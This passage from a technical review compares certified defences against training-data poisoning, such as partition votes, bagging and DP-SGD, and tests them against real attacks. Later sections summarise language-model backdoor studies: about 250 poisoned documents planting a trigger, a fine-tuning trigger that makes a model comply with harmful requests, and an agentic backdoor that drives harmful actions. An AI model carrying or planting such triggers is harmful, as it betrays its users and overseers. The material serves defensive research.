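The most striking result for differential privacy comes from Liu and colleagues on Fashion-MNIST, which has the same format as MNIST but shows ten kinds of clothing instead of digits. At radius 80, their method had a certified accuracy of 52.21%, while none of the other methods exceeded 27.23%. Its median radius was 56% larger than bagging's, and its largest radius was 130% larger.

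The experiments covered three datasets.

| Dataset | Architecture | Differentially private models | Training data for each model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST and Fashion-MNIST | LeNet-5 | 1,000 | Full training set |
| CIFAR-10 | A simple network from a software tutorial | 500 | 10,000 images |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 500 | 10,000 images |

Batches contained about 128 examples. The noise level σ was 3 for most comparisons but 0.2 for ResNet-18. On CIFAR-10, the largest certified radius from averaging the models' scores was twice the largest from the other methods.

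To make the comparison fair, Liu and colleagues used the same architectures for all the methods and the same number of models for bagging as for DP-SGD. They also adjusted the size of bagging's subsamples until its certified accuracy at radius zero matched their own.

Two of the baselines are still hard to interpret. Ma and colleagues bound the average accuracy over the noise, which is different from the share of images with a certificate. Liu and colleagues plot all radii as symmetric differences. But if they used bagging's published certificate without converting it, the bagging result at radius 80 covers 80 replacements, which is a much stronger guarantee than covering 80 insertions or deletions.

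The result also relies on the group-privacy formula that Saxena and colleagues found to be wrong. Their corrected Rényi bound is so conservative that it would certify nothing at radius 80 in this experiment.

However, the 52.21% may well be achievable with a better proof. For batches of 128 from 60,000 images, the original formula understates the combined effect of 80 poisoned examples by roughly a tenth. But converting a Rényi limit into a certificate also wastes much of the available radius. If the privacy loss is close to that of Gaussian noise, the Rényi condition certifies a prediction as long as the total shift, in standard deviations of the noise, is below

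(√(−ln *p*<sub>2</sub>) − √(−ln *p*<sub>1</sub>)) / √2.

For a vote of 90% to 10%, this is 0.84. The exact limit for Gaussian noise is 1.28, about 50% more, which would outweigh the error in the formula. Recalculating the certificates for the same 1,000 models with privacy profiles would therefore probably give radii at least as large as the originals. Saxena and colleagues trained new models on MNIST and CIFAR-10 instead, so this remains an estimate.

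### DP-SGD with valid accounting

Saxena and colleagues compared DP-SGD with their own analysis, DP-SGD with the corrected Rényi limit, and a partition vote. Training for both DP-SGD and the partition vote started from the same pretrained ResNet-18, which especially helps the partition vote.

The DP-SGD models trained for 8 passes over the data, with 50 altered copies of each image to improve accuracy. The partition vote used 100 shards for CIFAR-10, and 100, 150 or 200 for MNIST. Its models could train for up to 400 passes, because longer training doesn't weaken a partition certificate.

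The new analysis certified more than the corrected Rényi limit on both datasets. Saxena and colleagues plot the results as curves without printing the values, and they don't rank DP-SGD against the partition vote in the text.

Their settings are still enough to calculate the largest radius each method could reach. The table assumes that 1,000 DP-SGD models all agree, which proves a vote share of 99.3%. It also uses the Gaussian approximation that Saxena and colleagues found to be close in this setting.

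| Method | Largest possible radius, CIFAR-10 | Largest possible radius, MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD, privacy profile, 8 passes | About 51 | About 56 |
| DP-SGD, privacy profile, 15 passes | About 37 | About 41 |
| Partition vote, 100 shards | 50 | 50 |
| Partition vote, 200 shards | Not tested | 100 |

By a similar calculation, the corrected Rényi limit can certify only about four changes on CIFAR-10 after 8 passes. Using privacy profiles therefore gives much larger certificates for the same trained models.

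On CIFAR-10, DP-SGD and a partition vote with 100 shards have almost the same maximum certifiable attack size, so their ranking depends on how often their models agree on the right answer. On MNIST, a vote with 200 shards can certify larger attacks than 1,000 DP-SGD models can. Training 10,000 models would raise DP-SGD's maximum there only to about 73.

Training DP-SGD for 15 passes instead of 8 to close a gap in accuracy lowers its largest possible radius by about a quarter.

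### What makes a comparison fair

The number of shards can matter more than the voting method. On CIFAR-10 at radius 20, a run-off with 250 shards certified 37.90% and a majority vote with 250 shards certified 34.01%, but a run-off with 50 shards certified only 21.30%. At radius 10, the run-off did better with 50 shards (49.09%) than with 250 (46.14%). A fair comparison would use each method's best setting at each radius, chosen without looking at the test results.

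Those settings also differ in accuracy without an attack. The CIFAR-10 majority vote was 70% accurate with 50 shards and 56% with 250. Someone who expects few attacks may prefer the first ensemble, although it can't certify any prediction beyond radius 25. Matching the methods' accuracy on clean data, as Liu and colleagues did for bagging, removes this difference but may prevent a method from using the setting that gives it the largest radius.

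The architecture can also change how the methods rank. Liu and colleagues found that the relative performance of bagging and partition voting differed from that in the original papers, and attributed this to the change of architecture. Pretraining can have a similar effect, so readers can learn little about the certificates by comparing a pretrained ResNet-18 with a Network-in-Network trained from scratch.

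The best number of shards depends on the certificate. Certifying against large attacks requires many shards under the standard certificate, but the white-box certificate in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* gave a larger median radius with ten shards than with 1,000. An experiment that fixes the number of shards in advance may therefore favour one certificate over another.

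The choice between pointwise and collective certificates makes a smaller difference. Wang and colleagues calculated both for one insertion or deletion. With their 50-model CIFAR-10 ensemble, 67.85% of test images had a correct prediction with a pointwise certificate, while the collective certificate guaranteed an accuracy of 68.79%. Comparing one method's pointwise figure with another's collective figure would therefore make equally good methods appear almost one percentage point apart, which is about as large as some of the real gains in these papers.

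Two rankings are well supported because each compares certificates on the same models. A run-off certifies more than a majority vote against medium and large attacks, though it can certify a fraction of a point less against small ones. For DP-SGD, privacy profiles certify more than the corrected Rényi limit. Finite Aggregation certifies more than a plain majority vote only against small and medium attacks, and it takes many times more computation. No experiment here reliably ranks partition voting, bagging and DP-SGD against each other.

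### Why abstract interpretation is missing

Abstract interpretation has no comparable results for CIFAR-10 or GTSRB. A full training run with ten classes (CIFAR-10) or 43 (GTSRB) is close to the worst case for interval bounds. Saxena and colleagues count bound propagation among the approaches that work only for simple training procedures, particular kinds of model or narrow sets of attacks.

The attack limits are also hard to convert, because Abstract Gradient Training usually assumes a limit on poisoned examples per batch rather than across the whole dataset. Its one direct comparison with voting covers only label flips.

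For insertions, the closest comparison is between Antidote and the 1,200-model majority vote. Antidote certified 38 of 100 MNIST 1/7 images against insertions of about 0.5% of the training set. The majority vote certified 77% of images on full MNIST against 300 insertions or deletions, also 0.5%, although telling ten digits apart is harder than telling two apart. But Antidote's result is for one small decision tree that a person can read and check, and a defender who needs such a model can't use a vote among 1,200 neural networks instead.

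## How do certified amounts compare with real attacks?

A certified radius and a successful attack together bound the smallest number of changes an attacker needs. That number is larger than the radius and no larger than the number of changes the attack made.

In the toy spam filter with ten shards, the certificate covers three changes, and the smallest successful attack takes eight. A spammer who doesn't know how the filter sorts accounts, and so spreads fake reports evenly over the shards, needs between 14 and 18. The certificate falls short of eight because its proof assumes that one report can reverse any shard, and the spammer needs more than eight because many of the reports go to shards that don't need reversing. Someone who knows only that the certificate covers three changes and the attack took 14 can't tell how much of the gap comes from each cause.

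Exact certification removes the gap between the certified amount of poisoning and the amount an attack needs, but only for very small models. For larger ones, researchers have to attack the model and see how close the amount they need is to the certified amount.

### Attacks on differentially private learners

Ma and colleagues made an early measurement of this kind. They proved that *k* changes can divide the attacker's expected cost by at most e<sup>kε</sup>, and tested how close a real two-step attack comes to that limit.

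1. Choose *k* training examples to alter. One method picks the examples for which a small change would affect the cost most. The other lets every example move, with a penalty for moving far, and picks the *k* that moved furthest.
2. Alter the chosen examples in many small steps, each of which lowers the cost for a fresh draw of the learner's noise. After each step, bring the values back into the permitted range so that the poisoned examples don't stand out.

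In one experiment, an attacker poisoned the training data of a differentially private logistic regression with ε = 0.1, trained on 317 points in a plane. The attacker tried to minimise half the squared distance between the model's parameters and a chosen target. The expected value of this measure was still 3.43 after the attacker altered 10 points, and it fell to 1.20 after all 317 were altered. For 317 changes, the theorem's lower limit is about 10<sup>−14</sup> times the value on clean data, which is practically zero and far below the 1.20 that the attack reached.

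Ma and colleagues suggest that the gap may arise because the theorem uses only the privacy guarantee and not the details of how the learner works, or because a better attack exists. The first cause must explain part of the gap in this experiment, because the noise scatters the trained models and keeps their average squared distance from any target well above zero, whatever the training data.

The attacks also worked on real data. In a test on the medical records of 310 orthopaedic patients, again with ε = 0.1, the attacker wanted the model to classify ten similar patients with abnormal spines as normal. The attack lowered the expected loss for the false labels below 0.69, the loss of a model that gives both answers equal probability. In a test on 1,598 red wines with ε = 1, altering the records of 100 wines made the model rate a poor wine much higher. With these settings, the theorem would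 allow the loss the attacker tries to reduce to fall by a factor of about 10<sup>43</sup>, so it offers no practical protection.

Weaker privacy made the attacks more effective. With 100 altered points, the attack's cost came closer to its theoretical lower limit as ε rose from 0.1 to 0.5. When the cost can't be negative, that limit is already about 1/22,000 of the clean cost at ε = 0.1 and can barely fall further, so the gap narrowed mainly because the attack reached a lower cost.

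### The same number of examples, a stronger attack

An attack's success can depend heavily on which examples the attacker poisons. Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026), in *Pick Your Poison*, fine-tuned a language model with 8 billion parameters to test three backdoors. They kept the clean data and the number of poisoned examples fixed, and varied only which examples they poisoned. The attacks' success rates ranged from 3% to 80%.

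Most evaluations choose the poisoned examples at random, which can make a model look much safer than it is. There are about 10<sup>21</sup> ways to choose nine examples from 900, so trying them all is impossible. Ranking examples individually is quicker but can also miss the most effective set, because two examples that work well separately may have the same effect on the model.

Muhamed and colleagues instead used the results of a few hundred fine-tuning runs to train a small model to predict how well a whole set of examples would work, then tested only the most promising sets. On average, this raised the success rate by 30 percentage points over the best method that scores examples separately. Ma and colleagues also ranked examples separately when choosing which to alter, so a better choice might have narrowed the gap they found.

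### A backdoor from about 250 documents

Language models learn from web pages, to which almost anyone can contribute. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%, which is a very large number of documents for a large model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough to poison a model.

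They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They tested each of these eight set-ups with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents placed at random positions in the training data, and repeated every run with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

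The poisoned documents trained the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Souly and colleagues measured the effect with perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict, and counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 for every model size, but 100 documents were never enough for a successful attack. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet it was no harder to poison. This is probably because larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the smaller share of poisoned documents in their training data.

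Fine-tuning gave similar results. Souly and colleagues taught an 8-billion-parameter model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the attack's success rate for a given number of poisoned examples.

The figure of 250 applies to one simple backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

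Other backdoors seem to require more poison. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor that makes an AI agent take a harmful action. The backdoor survived later training on clean data and worked more often in larger models. But with 2,500 poisoned documents, it worked on only 1.4% of prompts, in a single run with a 4-billion-parameter model and 32 attempts per prompt. With 200 times as many documents, the same trigger worked on 20%.

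*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) also found that success in fine-tuning depends on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data, but its backdoor never worked with fewer than 750. The number needed can fall as models grow. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), a model with 7 billion parameters needed fewer poisoned examples than one with 1.5 billion.

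The share of poisoned data still matters for a model's general quality. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) found that the increase in perplexity on clean text roughly follows a power of the poisoned share. They didn't measure whether backdoors succeed.

### What it would take to certify against 250 documents

To certify *k* changes with a partition vote, Ghitu and Wicker require a lead of at least 2*k* + 1 votes, because each change can reduce the lead by two. Certifying 250 insertions therefore takes a lead of 501 votes, or 500 if ties go to the leader. The defender needs at least that many shards even if every base model agrees, regardless of the size of the dataset.

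If the vote splits 80% to 20%, the defender needs 835 shards, for a vote of 668 to 167. Bagging similarly limits each model's training data to at most about 0.28% of the total, even if all the models agree, compared with 0.2% when the data is split into 501 shards.

The next table applies this to the models that Souly and colleagues trained. The last column gives the model size that suits one shard at their ratio of 20 tokens per parameter.

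| Full model | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents | Tokens in each of 501 shards | Model size for one shard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 24 million | 1.2 million parameters |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 80 million | 4 million |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 279 million | 14 million |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 519 million | 26 million |

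A vote among 501 models with 26 million parameters each would be far less capable than one model with 13 billion. But larger datasets help the defender here, because each shard grows while the number of shards stays the same. Ghitu and Wicker's 500-model ensemble came close to certifying 250 changes, but only for fine-tuning data, and this attack poisons pretraining data.

The certificate may also greatly understate how much poison the vote can withstand. It assumes that one document can control a base model, whereas 100 documents weren't enough to plant the gibberish backdoor in any model that Souly and colleagues trained. If the base models were equally resistant, the attacker would need to put more than 100 documents into each of 251 shards, or over 25,000 in total. This estimate is rough because the base models would be much smaller than any in the study, and a different attack might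 need fewer documents.

These figures cover only the training side of a backdoor attack. The defender needs the 501-vote lead on the prompt that contains the trigger. If the trigger is an unusual string of characters, it might split the votes even among clean models.

### How much poison can any defence tolerate?

A better proof or defence could raise the certified radius, but only up to a limit. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, by Wang, Levine and Feizi, puts that limit at *N*/*n* poisoned examples, up to a constant factor, where *N* is the size of the training set and *n* is the number of clean examples the best learner needs. With 50,000 training images and a learner that needs 200, the limit would be on the order of 250 insertions or deletions.

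The formal version concerns a single test input *x*.

- Let *n* be the smallest number of clean examples with which some plausible learner gives the most likely label for *x* with at least a fixed probability τ.
- Then for every plausible learner and every *N*, an attacker who knows the distribution of clean data can reduce the probability of that label to that of a random guess. On average, the attack takes at most a constant times *N*/*n* insertions and deletions.

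The word "plausible" excludes learners that ignore the training data, such as one that always answers "cat". The idea behind the conjecture is that if one example in *n* is poisoned, a sample just large enough to learn from will contain one poisoned example on average.

The paper analyses three simplified problems. The easiest to follow is memorisation, where a learner must remember the labels of *m* unrelated inputs. With *m* = 1,000, a learner needs about *n* = 1,000 random examples to have a 63% chance of seeing the input it will be tested on. In a training set of *N* = 50,000, that input appears about 50 times. An attacker can pick a label at random and give it to all 50 copies, which leaves the learner no information about the true label. This takes at most about 100 insertions and deletions, or 2*N*/*n*.

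In the second problem, the inputs are already grouped, and the learner only has to find each group's label. In the third, each class is a round cloud of points (a Gaussian distribution), and the correct label is that of the nearest centre.

For other problems, the paper offers a supporting argument. Suppose the data could come from either of two distributions, which give different correct labels for *x* and have a total variation distance of *d*. An attacker can make data from one look exactly like data from the other by changing about *dN* examples. A learner needs at least about 1/*d* clean examples to tell the distributions apart. If that many are enough, *n* is about 1/*d*, so the attacker changes about *N*/*n* examples, as the conjecture predicts.

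But a learner may need many more than 1/*d* examples, and then the prediction can be far too low. Suppose two classes lie on a line, each with a standard deviation of 1, and their centres are 1 and 1.01 away from the test input. With 11,000 clean examples, comparing the class averages gives the right answer about 70% of the time, and no learner can do much better. So for a million training examples, *N*/*n* is about 90. Yet it takes roughly 4,000 insertions or deletions to defeat a classifier that compares the class medians. The third problem therefore fits the conjecture only if the centres' distances from the input differ by enough, or if the constant may depend on the problem.

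Where the conjecture holds, a partition vote with the most data-efficient base models is within a constant factor of the best defence, so the way to certify more is to find base models that learn from less data. Wang, Levine and Feizi tested this by training the base models on automatically altered copies of the images. On CIFAR-10, the models reached similar accuracy with half as much data, so the defender could use twice as many shards, and the number of insertions and deletions certified at similar accuracy roughly doubled. On GTSRB, that number more than tripled.

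The same reasoning may explain why nearest-neighbour classifiers certified more than partition votes in earlier comparisons. The nearest-neighbour classifiers used hand-designed image features, which let them learn from few examples. When the base models in a partition vote used nearest neighbours with the same features, the vote became about as robust as the nearest-neighbour defences.

The conjecture is about the limits of the best possible defence, whereas Souly and colleagues studied ordinary training with no defence. Their result that 250 poisoned documents are enough at every dataset size is therefore compatible with the best defence tolerating a number that grows with *N*.

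The conjecture also considers attacks on one input at a time. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) points out that the conjecture may overestimate the strength of attacks meant to cause errors on many inputs, because each input may require different poisoned examples. An attacker who wants to raise a model's overall error rate may therefore need many more changes than *N*/*n*.
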